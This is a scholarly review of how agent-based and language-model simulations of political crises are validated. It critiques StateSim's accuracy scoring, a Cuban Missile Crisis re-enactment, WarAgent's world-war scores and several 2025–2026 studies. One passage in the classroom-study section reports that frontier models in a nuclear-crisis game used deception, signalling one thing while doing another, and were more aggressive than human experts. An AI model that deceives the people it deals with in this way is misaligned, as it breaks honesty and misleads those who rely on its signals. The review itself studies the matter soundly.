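The StateSim tests were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to forecast political instability in Asia. The Pennsylvania team predicted five kinds of event: rebellion (a fight for separation or autonomy), insurgency (an attempt to overthrow the government, including by coup), domestic political crisis, violence between ethnic or religious groups, and state repression. The programme's list had international crises instead of state repression. StateSim calculates a likelihood for each of the team's five event types from roughly two dozen indicators. The indicators for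 rebellion include the number of attacks and how often a minority's members claim discrimination, and those for insurgency include corruption at the top of government.

Bharathy and Silverman fitted the model to 1998–2003, adjusting the indicator weights so that simulated events occurred when real ones had. They then used those weights to predict each quarter of 2004–2006, which they had held out of the fitting. (Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020) later reported in *StateSim* that the fitting data covered only 2002 and 2003.) One strength of the design is that the experts who filled in the questionnaires did not also code the real events.

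However, the simulation was not fully independent of events in the test period. According to Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, the programme was funded from 2007 to 2011. The experts who described conditions in the earlier period therefore probably knew what had happened next. The team also entered the tsunami of December 2004 into the model. The simulated likelihood of a Thai rebellion then fell in early 2005 and recovered, as the real conflict did. This fairly tests how the simulated country responds to a disaster, but not whether anyone could have forecast the lull.

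### Accuracy, precision and recall

The published scores use three measures. Accuracy is the share of all scored predictions that were right. Precision is the share of predicted events that happened, and recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted. The 2012 paper gives the figures for Bangladesh and Thailand. Silverman and colleagues add figures for four countries, including Sri Lanka and Vietnam, from 240 predictions that a DARPA contractor made with the team's models. Schrodt lists the programme's benchmarks for quarterly forecasts of 2005–2006.

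| | Bangladesh | Thailand | All four countries | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Precision | 66% | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Recall | 81% | 75% | 84% | 80% |

The four-country figures are close to those in the other two columns, so Bharathy and Silverman do not seem to have picked the two countries where the model did best. In every case, accuracy is above the benchmark and precision is below it.

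StateSim's accuracy figures leave out 30 to 40 per cent of its predictions. The model produces a likelihood between 0 and 1, averaged over several runs, while the record shows only whether an event happened. The team therefore counted a likelihood of 0.65 or more as a yes and 0.35 or less as a no, and dropped everything in between as "uncertain". Bharathy and Silverman call this conservative, but it probably raised the scores, because the model was least sure of the dropped cases. An accuracy of 89 per cent on the remaining 60 to 70 per cent means that StateSim made a clear and correct prediction in only 53 to 62 per cent of all Thai cases. Bharathy and Silverman concede that the uncertain band may reflect a limited ability to tell whether some kinds of event will happen, such as violence between groups and state repression. A model can reasonably give no answer in some cases, but its score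 should appear next to the share of questions it answered.

The other correction is for how common the events were. If a country has a coup in one quarter out of a hundred, someone who always predicts "no coup" will be 99 per cent accurate. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy had this problem with a statistical model of crises in 25 countries. Crises occurred in about 6 per cent of the half-month periods they examined, so always predicting "no crisis" would have been about 94 per cent accurate. The model's accuracy usually exceeded 90 per cent, but they judged its precision and recall too low.

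Bharathy and Silverman do not say how often the events occurred, but their three percentages nearly determine it. For every 100 scored predictions for Bangladesh, they imply about 21 real events, of which StateSim predicted 17 and missed 4, plus 9 false alarms. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 79 times, compared with StateSim's 87. For Thailand, the same calculation gives 82 for always answering "no" and 89 for StateSim. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and may be averages over the kinds of event. Five kinds of event over 12 quarters make 60 predictions per country, of which about 40 fell outside the uncertain band and were scored, so StateSim's advantage over always answering "no" was about three predictions in each country.

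The paper compares StateSim with a coin toss, which is much easier to beat than a forecaster who always answers "no". Bharathy and Silverman also propose 80 per cent accuracy as a "liberal" pass mark for an exploratory model. Always answering "no" would narrowly miss that mark in Bangladesh and pass it in Thailand.

StateSim's predictions were still informative. It caught at least three-quarters of the events, whereas always answering "no" would catch none. When it predicted an event in Bangladesh, it was right 66 per cent of the time, about three times as often as a randomly placed prediction would have been. The team also varied the cut-off and plotted recall against the rate of false alarms, and the curve lies well above the line that guessing would produce. A harder comparison would be with a forecaster who expects each quarter to repeat the last one, which is a strong strategy when conflicts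 are long-running. Thailand's separatist rebellion continued for most of the test period, and Bangladesh had none at any point in it.

The statistical models in the same programme did better than StateSim on that curve. Silverman and colleagues accept this and recommend using statistical models for early warning and reserving StateSim for countries where analysts want to understand the instability and try out policies. This is sensible, but it means that the forecasting scores do not test StateSim's main use, because a model could predict which quarters will be violent and still be wrong about what a ceasefire would do.

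### One leader's decisions

The team also compared the simulated leader of Thailand with the real one, whom Silverman and colleagues identify as the prime minister. In the test data the real leader took 52 decisions affecting the separatist minority in the south, and the simulated leader took 56. The team sorted them all into three categories:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
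| Real leader | 71% | 4% | 24% |
| Simulated leader | 77% | 4% | 20% |

The shares are close. About 5 per cent of the simulated decisions would have to change category for the two rows to agree. To put a number on the match, Bharathy and Silverman use a measure they call mutual entropy:

M(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

X is the series of simulated decisions and Y the series of real ones. The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable the simulated decisions are, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain once we know the real ones. The team interprets an M of 0 as a match and 1 as no correlation. It found M to be below 0.05 and concluded that the simulated leader "seems faithful to his real world counterpart".

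But the printed formula is the standard one for mutual information, which is higher when the real and simulated decisions are more closely related. It is zero when knowing the real decision doesn't help predict the simulated one. If the simulated leader had copied every decision of the real one, H(X|Y) would be zero and M would equal H(X), which is about 0.9 with logarithms to base 2. If the simulated leader had attacked at every opportunity, H(X) and therefore M would be zero, which the team would read as the best possible result.

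The low value makes sense if the team instead pooled all 108 decisions and measured how much a decision's category tells us about which leader took it. This mutual information is low exactly when the two rows of the table are alike. The team may have intended this calculation, but with the shares above it gives well under 0.01, while Silverman and colleagues report 0.045 for what appears to be the same test, so the published number is hard to interpret. The threshold for passing also changed, from far below 0.1 for M in 2012 to anything below 1 in 2020. Bharathy and Silverman acknowledge that no benchmark exists for an acceptable value.

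The percentages are better evidence than M, but they ignore the order of events. A year of conciliation followed by two of repression gives the same percentages as the reverse order. They also do not show whether the simulated leader was harsh on the same occasions as the real one. A random generator set to 71 per cent negative, 4 per cent neutral and 24 per cent positive would match the historical percentages better than StateSim did.

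### What happens with finer categories

Bharathy and Silverman's next test deals with the problem that history happened only once. They ran the simulation 30 times and measured how far each run's decisions were from those of the other 29, and how far the real decisions were from the simulated ones. If the real decisions are no further from the runs than the runs are from each other, the real history could plausibly have been one of the runs.

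Their measure of distance is chi-square. For each category of action, it takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it, divides by E, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The team ran the test with two to nine categories. The paper gives average values for the real leader and three of the runs. Runs 1 and 30 have identical values throughout, so the table here leaves out run 30.

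| Number of categories | Real leader | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.46 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 7.90 | 0.53 | 11.63 |
| 8 | 9.76 | 7.32 | 27.41 |
| 9 | 123.65 | 4.22 | 22.91 |

These numbers can be compared only within a row. Splitting a category can raise chi-square but never lower it, so a larger value further down the table does not by itself mean a worse match. With three categories, the real leader's 1.27 lies well within the spread of the simulated runs, the result Bharathy and Silverman emphasise. With two categories, he is closer to the simulations than either sample run. With four he is further away than both, and with nine he is more than five times as far away as run 2.

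The nine-category figure may exaggerate the mismatch. Fifty-two decisions in nine categories average fewer than six per category, and chi-square is unreliable when expected counts are small. If an action occurs once in a simulated run and the real leader took it 11 times, that category alone adds (11 − 1)²/1 = 100 to the total. Bharathy and Silverman prefer three categories for a similar reason. They cite a rule of thumb that each category should hold at least five decisions, and say three or four categories satisfy it.

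By the team's figures, three categories do not satisfy that rule, because only about two of the 52 decisions (4 per cent) are neutral. Another textbook rule they mention, 2n^(2/5), gives about ten categories as a starting point for this many decisions. The team settled on three after seeing how the results varied, partly because positive, neutral and negative are easy to tell apart. These are reasonable considerations, and the team deserves credit for printing the unfavourable columns, but a choice made after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one made beforehand.

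The scores in all the columns can be correct, because the simulated prime minister may have had roughly the same balance of negative and positive acts as the real one while choosing different acts within each group. Arresting suspects and sending in troops, for example, would both count as negative. Three categories may be enough for a broad question, such as whether this government leans towards repression. Predicting how the government would respond to a particular provocation requires the finer categories, for which the evidence is poor.

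Another weakness of the test is that a simulation can pass by being erratic. The more its runs differ from each other, the more likely real history is to fall within their range.

### Grievance over time

Unlike the tests of the leader's decisions, the comparison of grievances does take time into account. StateSim estimates how aggrieved a group feels. Nobody measured this in reality, so the team used deaths and injuries from the conflict as a stand-in, smoothed both series with moving averages, and compared them using Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, this takes every pair of dates and checks whether the two series moved in the same direction between them:

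τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / total pairs

The result is 1 if the series always agree on direction, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average between the real data and the simulated runs was 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated series. The average between one simulated run and another was 0.62, or agreement on about 81 per cent of pairs.

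By this measure, the simulated histories resembled each other much more than they resembled the real one. Bharathy and Silverman reply that the real data is no more of an outlier than about half of the simulated runs. Their reply has some merit, because the average of 0.62 combines two groups. About half of the comparisons between runs were above 0.75, and nearly all the rest were below 0.5, with 31 per cent below 0.25. The simulation seems to have produced at least two distinct courses of events. Even so, 83 per cent of the comparisons with the real data were below 0.25, and none reached 0.5.

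Casualties are also an imperfect measure of grievance, which may explain some of the gap. But two series that both drift upwards will agree on most pairs even if they are unrelated, and smoothing makes such agreement look more statistically significant than it is. The team partly addressed drift by comparing the slopes of the two series, which correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. This suggests a modest relationship between changes in simulated grievance and changes in real violence.

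### Were the mistimed coups a success?

StateSim's likelihood of insurgency rose in both countries. The official record for the test period showed two cases in Thailand and none in Bangladesh, so the scoring counted warnings about Bangladesh as errors. On 11–12 January 2007, less than two weeks after the test period ended, Bangladesh had a change of government that some analysts described as an undeclared military coup. Bharathy and Silverman argue that the model got the timing wrong but captured the mechanism. Its indicators showed corruption, political crisis and a government losing legitimacy, and these conditions did precede a military takeover. On this view, the likelihood describes a danger that builds over a long period, and a quarter-by-quarter score penalises early warnings.

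The argument has some force, because a warning followed by a coup a few months later is more useful than a warning followed by nothing, and a yes-or-no score for each quarter treats the two alike. Thailand may have been a better result than the paper claims. Its main text dates the Thai coup to 2007, but the coup took place in September 2006. According to the appendix, the Thai likelihood was well above the cut-off for the last three quarters of what appears to be 2006, so the warning was already in place when the coup happened. The Bangladeshi case is weaker, because the appendix describes the likelihood as above the cut-off in the first quarter, about a year before the takeover.

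The team reinterpreted the Bangladeshi warnings after learning what had happened. If a coup outside the test period can turn a false alarm into a success, the same rule has to apply to every other false alarm. In the paper, the team does not re-examine those or state how late a coup could come and still count. Both countries had had several coups before, so a standing prediction of another would have had a good chance of coming true eventually. Ward, Metternich and colleagues, who built statistical models for the same DARPA programme, warn in *Stepping into the Future* (2012) that political scientists can produce a convincing explanation for almost any crisis once it is over.

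The indicators do not support the argument, because StateSim calculates the likelihood of insurgency from them. Whenever it predicts a coup, some of its indicators of corruption, mobilisation and lost legitimacy must be high, whether or not those things cause coups in Bangladesh. To support the claim about mechanism, the team would need to show that simulated corruption and discontent followed independent measurements of both. The team could also have set a rule in advance, for instance that a prediction is correct if a coup follows within four quarters, and applied it to all four countries. Bharathy and Silverman acknowledged the timing error in Bangladesh in the early version of the paper, *Validating Agent Based Social Systems Models* (2010), and made the same claim about the indicators, but did not propose such a rule.

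## How well do language-model agents re-enact documented crises?

*From Script to Stage* re-enacts the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis with language models making the decisions, whereas StateSim's prime minister chose each action by formula. The simulated decisions scored 53.50 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones when measured by sentence embeddings, and 72.50 when rated by the model judge. A version with a hardline Kennedy scored almost as well, even though fighting broke out in it.

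### Staging the Cuban Missile Crisis

The team's system, FSTS, is modelled on film production. A Screenwriter agent, running on GPT-4o, turns a user's request into a script with five parts: a goal, a list of influencing factors, the variables to record, the settings to try and a storyline. Director agents, running on GPT-5 mini, check each part and send it back if they find a fault. For the missile crisis, the Screenwriter wrote ten candidate scripts, and the winning one had 29 influencing factors, such as each leader's hostility and tolerance for risk. The system then creates the agents, which play through 13 simulated days.

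A Director also checks at each time step whether events have left the storyline and, if they have, injects a "Correction Event" to bring them back. The agents observe the situation, reason about it and act only after this check. The user requested a first set of experiments that would reconstruct the real events as accurately as possible, so the storyline presumably followed history. The Director's corrections may therefore account for part of the match, and the team does not report how many there were. The simulated risk of war rose on 19 October and again on 23–24 October, when the script had scheduled outside events.

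The team revised its prompt after seeing the results. The first version was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis". The final version named the factors to study, asked for a measure of international tension and limited the participants to two countries. Revising a prompt is normal, but here the team used the same crisis to guide the revisions and to test the simulation.

The historical record in this study lists ten dated events, each with the action a government or leader took. For example, on 20 October Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes. The simulation ended in peace with tense relations, as the real crisis did.

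But the correct ending is weak evidence that the simulation re-enacts the crisis well. In another experiment, apparently on the same crisis, the team varied five factors and ran all 243 combinations. About 71 per cent ended in "peace with tension", 9 per cent in peace, 12 per cent in a local war and 8 per cent in total war. The simulation therefore reaches the historical ending under most settings, including many that do not describe 1962.

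### A wrong history with nearly the same score

In the altered run, the team made Kennedy take a consistently hard line. Small-scale fighting broke out between American and Soviet forces on 23–24 October, and the crisis ended in limited conflict. The embedding score fell only from 53.50 to 50.88, and the judge's score from 72.50 to 66.30.

The team also ran separate tests with parts of the system removed, still trying to reproduce the real crisis. The table shows those results beside those of the hardline run.

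| Version of the simulation | Similarity to history, by model judge |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5 |
| Full system with a hardline Kennedy, ending in limited conflict | 66.3 |
| Agents without emotions or specialist knowledge | 63.2 |
| No feedback mechanism | 59.6 |
| No Director oversight | 51.4 |
| Agents with only an identity label | 42.1 |

If we had only these scores, we would pick the hardline run as the second-best account of October 1962.

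Some of this has a reasonable explanation. Four of the ten reference events come before 23 October, when the hardline run left the historical path, and a hardline Kennedy could have formed the same crisis committee and given the same televised speech. Some of the later events were Soviet actions. A run can match most of the historical decisions and differ only in the few that settled the outcome, and a score that covers all the decisions together gives those few little weight. The team also does not report how the stripped-down runs ended, so they may have departed further from history than the hardline run did. But the judge may also reward well-informed, detailed text, which the full system produces whatever Kennedy decides.

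We also don't know how much the score varies by chance. In the tests that removed parts of the system, the team ran each version 30 times but published only averages. If two runs of the full system typically differ by six points, the judge's score for a single run cannot reliably distinguish the right history from the wrong one, though it probably can if they differ by only one point.

A more useful score would focus on the decisions that determined whether the crisis led to war. On 27 October a missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Kennedy's military advisers wanted to retaliate, but he replied to an earlier, conciliatory Soviet proposal instead. A rubric item for that choice would probably distinguish the two runs.

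### High scores without a war

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, simulated the outbreak of both world wars and part of China's Warring States period. In the First World War simulation, eight countries react to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand over several rounds. Each has a profile covering its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. A second agent, the country's "secretary", checks that each move is possible, for instance that a country does not accept an alliance nobody offered. The team disguised the countries' names because a language model may reproduce historical events from its training text, a risk that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also raise in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

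Hua and colleagues scored each simulation after six rounds, averaged the results over seven runs and took the historical facts from Wikipedia. For alliances they used mutual information to measure how well the simulated groups of allies matched the real ones. For declarations of war and mobilisation they used the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of items that the simulation and the record share, divided by the number that appear in either. These are the First World War scores out of 100:

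| Model | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude 2 | 60.7 | 16.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 7.8 | 78.1 |

The study has no baseline without a language model, but the scores of some simple rules are easy to calculate. According to the team's record, every country except the United States mobilised, so a rule that mobilises all eight would score 7/8, or 87.5%, less than five points below GPT-4. In the Warring States case all seven states mobilised, so the same rule would get a perfect score, as GPT-4 did.

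Some of these scores depend little on whether war breaks out. In three GPT-4 runs, Hua and colleagues replaced the assassination with a message that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened. No war followed, but Britain, France, Russia and Serbia still formed one alliance and Germany and Austria-Hungary another, and all eight countries had mobilised by the fifth round. These runs would score 87.5 for mobilisation. If the other two countries stayed unallied, the runs would also score about 89 for alliances under a common normalisation of the measure, which is higher than GPT-4's average in the runs where war did break out. Only the declarations of war distinguish these runs from the real crisis, and GPT-4 scored lowest on that measure.

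Encouragingly, the experiment also shows that the agents respond to events. War broke out in all seven GPT-4 runs with the assassination, in two of three with an Austro-Russian clash over the Dardanelles, in one of three with an Anglo-German naval incident, and in none without a trigger. Three runs each are too few to compare the two invented incidents, but the difference between the assassination and no trigger is clear.

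A simple rule based on Europe's alliances would also score higher than GPT-4 on declarations of war. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since the 1890s, whereas the simulated countries start with no alliances and have to form them within a few rounds. The rule would put Britain, France, Russia and Serbia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, with every member of one side at war with every member of the other. This would produce eight declarations of war, including all five on the team's list, for a score of 5/8, or 62.5, against GPT-4's 54.6. The rule benefits from hindsight, since Britain's entry was uncertain until the last days.

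Hua and colleagues left Britain's war with Germany off the list, although they set their cut-off at 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared it. The GPT-4 run with the most declarations contained all five listed wars and that one. The formula gives it 5/6, or 83, so it loses 17 points for including a war that happened.

Britain was also the country whose simulated behaviour differed most often from history. Britain declared war on Germany in one run out of seven, while France did so in five. In one run, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary. The United States signed at least one non-intervention treaty in every run and the Ottoman Empire did in six, although there were no such treaties in the real crisis.

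Hua and colleagues also read the runs and judged them highly plausible. When an agent departed from history, such as France sending friendly messages to Austria-Hungary, they explained why the move suited the interests of the agent's own country. These explanations may be right, but if mismatches can be explained this way, both matches and mismatches count in the simulation's favour.

### What a simple comparison model can do

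*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with rule-based ones, which the missile and world-war studies do not do. It simulates three 2025 controversies on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform: a public figure's luxury earrings, a court verdict on a harassment complaint at a university library, and a restaurant chain accused of serving pre-prepared food. Each simulation had between 1,500 and 2,000 agents, built from real users' earlier posts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, updated each agent's beliefs and emotions, inferred its motives, and then selected its actions and generated its text. In the rule-based version, each agent drew its type of action at random, with probabilities based on past behaviour.

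The table gives three of the nine measures, with the rule-based result first and the language-model result second. The mismatch in types of action is measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of the KL divergence that stays finite even when a behaviour is missing from one distribution.

| Measure | Earrings | Library | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real activity over time (higher is better) | 0.808 / 0.809 | 0.681 / 0.750 | 0.664 / 0.727 |
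| Mismatch in types of action (lower is better) | 0.427 / 0.193 | 0.318 / 0.073 | 0.312 / 0.148 |
| Similarity of interaction network (higher is better) | 0.479 / 0.895 | 0.869 / 0.850 | 0.528 / 0.885 |

In the earrings case, the simple rules followed the rise and fall of activity as well as the language model did. The reason seems to be the timing engine, which decides how many agents are active at each moment. It is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

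λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the rate of activity at time t, μ is a background rate, and each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds a boost of size α that fades at rate β. The team programmed the times of outside events, such as an official statement, in advance. The boost from an outside event is 16 times that of an ordinary user's action and fades more slowly.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the engine with a constant number of active agents, the correlation in the earrings case fell from 0.809 to 0.235. Most of the match in timing therefore came from the engine and its schedule of outside events, much as rises in tension in the missile simulation coincided with scheduled events. Even if the agents behaved quite unlike people, the peaks would still come at about the right times. The team set the engine's parameters by repeated trials and manual checks, apparently without holding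 out one of the controversies for testing.

The language model was more useful for predicting what people did once they were active. Compared with the rules, it more than halved the mismatch in types of action in all three cases. It matched the network of who interacted with whom much better in two cases, but slightly worse in the library case. Unlike the rules, the language model can also write posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of its posts differed from that of the real posts by 0.03 for the earrings, 0.05 for the restaurant and 0.20 for the library.

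A bare prompt is another useful baseline because it shows how much a more elaborate method adds to the same language model. In *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,052 decisions by 44 organisations, including Boeing and the BBC, from Wikipedia and technology news. They used the first 70 per cent of each organisation's record to build models of its behaviour and the rest to test predictions. A prediction scores 100 if it agrees with the real decision, 0 if it contradicts it, and 50 if it does neither.

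| Method | Wikipedia | News from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation and question only | 61.5 | 78.5 |
| With a human-written profile of the organisation | 62.0 | 79.8 |
| With a tree of rules learned from past decisions | 68.7 | 85.7 |

The best method scored about seven points more than the bare prompt on both sets. Most of its 85.7 is therefore not due to the method, since the model scores nearly as high when told only the situation. A forecaster whose predictions were always too vague to agree or conflict with what happened would score 50, so even the bare prompt's 61.5 on the other set is a weaker result than it seems.

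Agents in crisis simulations depend heavily on profiles, but adding a profile made almost no difference in Zou and colleagues' study, perhaps because organisations like Boeing are already familiar enough to the model. In the missile study, however, the score fell by 30 points when the agents had only identity labels. The two studies also differ in scoring and in what they removed, so the only safe course is to run each simulation with and without its profiles.

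### Models and people facing the same choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had played four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Middle East, US–China–Taiwan tensions, the dispute over Greenland and the wider Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a government or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus. The paper measured agreement as the share of decisions on which a model and the students chose the same option.

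| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

These crises are real, but the events in the exercises are partly hypothetical and students made the decisions, so the study tests agreement with human players rather than with a historical record. Its advantage is that people and models faced the same options.

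Solopova and colleagues report no chance baseline. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three options and a sixth with six. The top four models clearly beat that in the first round, but in the second every model scored within or just below the range that guessing could produce. The paper also reports no upper benchmark. If two groups of students agreed on only 55 per cent of decisions, Gemini's 54 per cent would be about as good as a model could do.

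The team interprets the lower agreement in the second round as a sign that models and people diverge as a crisis develops. That may be true, but the study's design could also explain the fall in two ways. First, the students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas each model had to give every actor's choices for both rounds in a single answer. The models therefore made their second-round choices without knowing what the other side had done. Second, the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round, so leaving it out lowers the second-round figures even if agreement on the other three exercises stayed the same.

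Models and students differed most clearly on economic measures. Claude, Mistral and Qwen favoured sanctions and interference with supply chains, while the students, ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards closer economic alignment with partners. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, although harsher menus of options could also produce this increase. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation even as the choices became more severe, so someone who scored only the explanations would miss the escalation.

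An earlier comparison found a larger difference in aggression than the classroom study did. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The classroom result may differ because that study used newer models, different menus of options, or students instead of experts. In Payne's own experiment, frontier models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis over several turns. Solopova and colleagues note that these models used deception, signalling one thing and doing another. The classroom design cannot test how a model reacts to being deceived, because a single answer covers every country.

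*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses many past crises as its benchmark. Eight models play out a dispute over Greenland by choosing among eight actions, which the study matches to categories in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. It then compares the models' choices with those of human actors in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Pooling crises gives a range of human behaviour instead of one outcome. But the people and the models faced different situations, so a mismatch might reflect something unusual about Greenland.

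### Do newer models do better?

No two of these studies apply the same score to the same case, so we can't track progress from one to the next. In the world-war study, GPT-4 scored 54.6 on declarations of war, while GPT-3.5, whose simulated wars included Britain against France, scored only 7.8. Hua and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning, because the weaker models failed to work out that an enemy's enemy could be an ally.

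The later evidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested individual agents with a single prompt and found that Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model, kept to its assigned personality less well than Qwen2.5-7B (0.45 against 0.48), though the difference is small compared with the variation between agents. The six models in the classroom study were all current in early 2026, yet their first-round agreement with the students ranged from 0.25 to 0.54.

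Greater capability might not raise the score, because re-enacting a crisis means repeating the real leaders' mistakes. A model that handled the summer of 1914 better than Europe's governments did would keep the peace and so score zero on declarations of war.

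## Which data should set the simulation's parameters, and which should test it?

A team that simulates a single episode can easily use it three times: to decide what rules the agents follow, to set the parameters and to test the result. Suppose the team simulating the invented provincial bank reads in an official inquiry that large depositors heard the bad news first. It writes a rule that spreads rumours to large depositors before small ones, then adjusts the speed of the rumours until withdrawals pass 10 per cent of deposits on day 2. The rubric has an item for each of these facts, and the run earns full marks on both only because the team built them in. Without the 4 points from these two items, the run's score falls from 8.5/14 (0.61) to 4.5/10 (0.45).

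A team can guard against this by marking the rubric items it used to build the simulation and publishing the score with and without them. But modellers who know that the bank closed may still never think to include the rescue that could have saved it. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta also warn in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, the working-paper version of their 2007 survey, that models of this kind have so many adjustable parts that they can produce almost any output. It therefore matters which data a team holds back for testing.

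### Ways to divide the evidence

| The team fits the simulation to | It tests on | A good result suggests that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier period | A later period | The simulation works beyond the fitted period | People may behave differently after a turning point |
| Some cases | Other cases | The rules hold outside the episode that inspired them | Comparable cases are few and often connected |
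| Data on individuals | The aggregate outcome | The agents' behaviour can produce the outcome in this environment | People may act differently in a survey or a laboratory |
| Some measures of a case | Other measures of the same case | The fit extends beyond the tuned measures | Measures of one episode tend to move together |

StateSim divided its evidence by time. In a nine-day bank run, a team could fit the simulation to the first three days and test it on the other six. If the panic has already started by day 3, the simulation only has to continue a trend, whereas a split before the panic tests whether the simulation can produce one. The team should choose the split date before it sees any results.

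Testing a simulation on cases that were not used to set its parameters is a stricter test. The researchers who simulated three Weibo controversies could have fitted their timing engine to two of them, tested it on the third, and repeated this with each controversy in turn. Three banks that fail after the same rise in interest rates would provide a weaker test, because their shared cause makes them closer to one case than to three.

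Setting the parameters from data on individuals leaves the whole episode free for testing, which suits a case with no close parallel. In Mersim, for instance, households follow rules taken from a survey rather than from the poverty rates the model calculates.

Holding back some measures of a case can reveal faults that the tuned measures miss. In *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for second-hand luxury goods. A language model wrote brand preferences once for each type of buyer, and a numerical program then drew purchases from them. The team divided the market into four parts, by sales channel and by where buyers lived, and fitted the simulation to 14 statistics of each part. In all four, the real market lay outside the range that the simulation could reach. The most consistent error was in the average price tier of the purchases, and adding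 a parameter for it brought the simulation closer but still not within range. The team then checked statistics that they had not used in the fitting, the diagnosis or the repair. They found that the simulation did not correctly reproduce how much buyers differ in the number of brands they buy, a fault that no earlier test had caught.

### A history-friendly model of the computer industry

Economists developed history-friendly modelling in the late 1990s to study how particular industries evolve, starting with the computer industry. They turn an existing explanation of an industry's history into a simulation and check whether the simulation reproduces the main events. They therefore use the same history both to build the model and to test it.

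The history centres on IBM. The company came to dominate the market for mainframes, the large computers used by big organisations, and kept that position when microprocessors replaced older components. It then entered the market for personal computers (PCs) without dominating it. In *History-Friendly models*, Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2001) explain how they simulated this. Firms start with random budgets and a random emphasis on cheapness or performance, and they spend money on research to improve their computers. Large organisations mainly want performance and buy mainframes. Small users care more about price and buy PCs once microprocessors make these possible. The probability that a group of customers chooses a given computer is proportional to:

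Mᵃ × (m + d₁)ᵇ × (A + d₂)ᶜ

M is the computer's merit, m is its maker's market share and A is its maker's advertising. The constants d₁ and d₂ give newcomers a chance. The exponent b determines how strongly customers stick with the market leader. Suppose an old firm has 80 per cent of the market and a new one has 5 per cent, but the new firm's computer is twice as good and the two advertise equally. If a and b are both 1, and d₁ is negligible, the old firm wins about 89 per cent of the purchases that go to either of them, compared with a third if b is 0.

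Economists who had studied the industry attributed IBM's hold on mainframes largely to brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching. Malerba and colleagues therefore gave b a high value in the mainframe market. They gave b a low value in the PC market, where loyalty mattered less, partly because rival machines could run the same software. When an established firm enters the PC market in the simulation, it founds a separate division, because IBM did.

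With these settings, which Malerba and colleagues call the "standard set", one firm quickly dominates mainframes. It switches to microprocessors in time to keep its lead, then takes a significant but not dominant share of the PC market. They counted these broad features as reproducing history and set no numerical range for the match.

Many separate rules had to combine to produce the result, so it was not automatic. But the leading firm's different fortunes in the two markets partly reflect the different values of b, which the team chose to represent the explanation it was testing. The team's original paper, *'History-Friendly' Models of Industry Evolution* (1999), made a suitably modest claim. It reported that a formal version of the existing theory was consistent and could generate the facts that the theory set out to explain. This tests whether the explanation is logical, which even a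 false explanation can be.

The team also changed the settings to see whether history would turn out differently. With weaker loyalty, the mainframe market became less concentrated. When microprocessors arrived earlier, before any firm dominated, the firm in IBM's position failed to gain a significant share of the PC market. That firm dominated the PC market as well when the team raised the returns to research spending and advertising, made entry to the PC market cheaper and let the new division take more of its parent's money. The model reaches the historical ending under only some settings, whereas the missile-crisis simulation reached peace with tension under most of the settings its team tried.

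These runs show what drives the model's result, but not what would have happened to the real IBM. The team's policy experiments, in which a regulator split the dominant mainframe firm in two, have the same limit, because nobody split the real IBM and there is no record to check them against. When the split came within ten years of the firm reaching a 75 per cent share, the market became concentrated again. When it came after 20 years, two large firms shared the market.

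### Objections and replies

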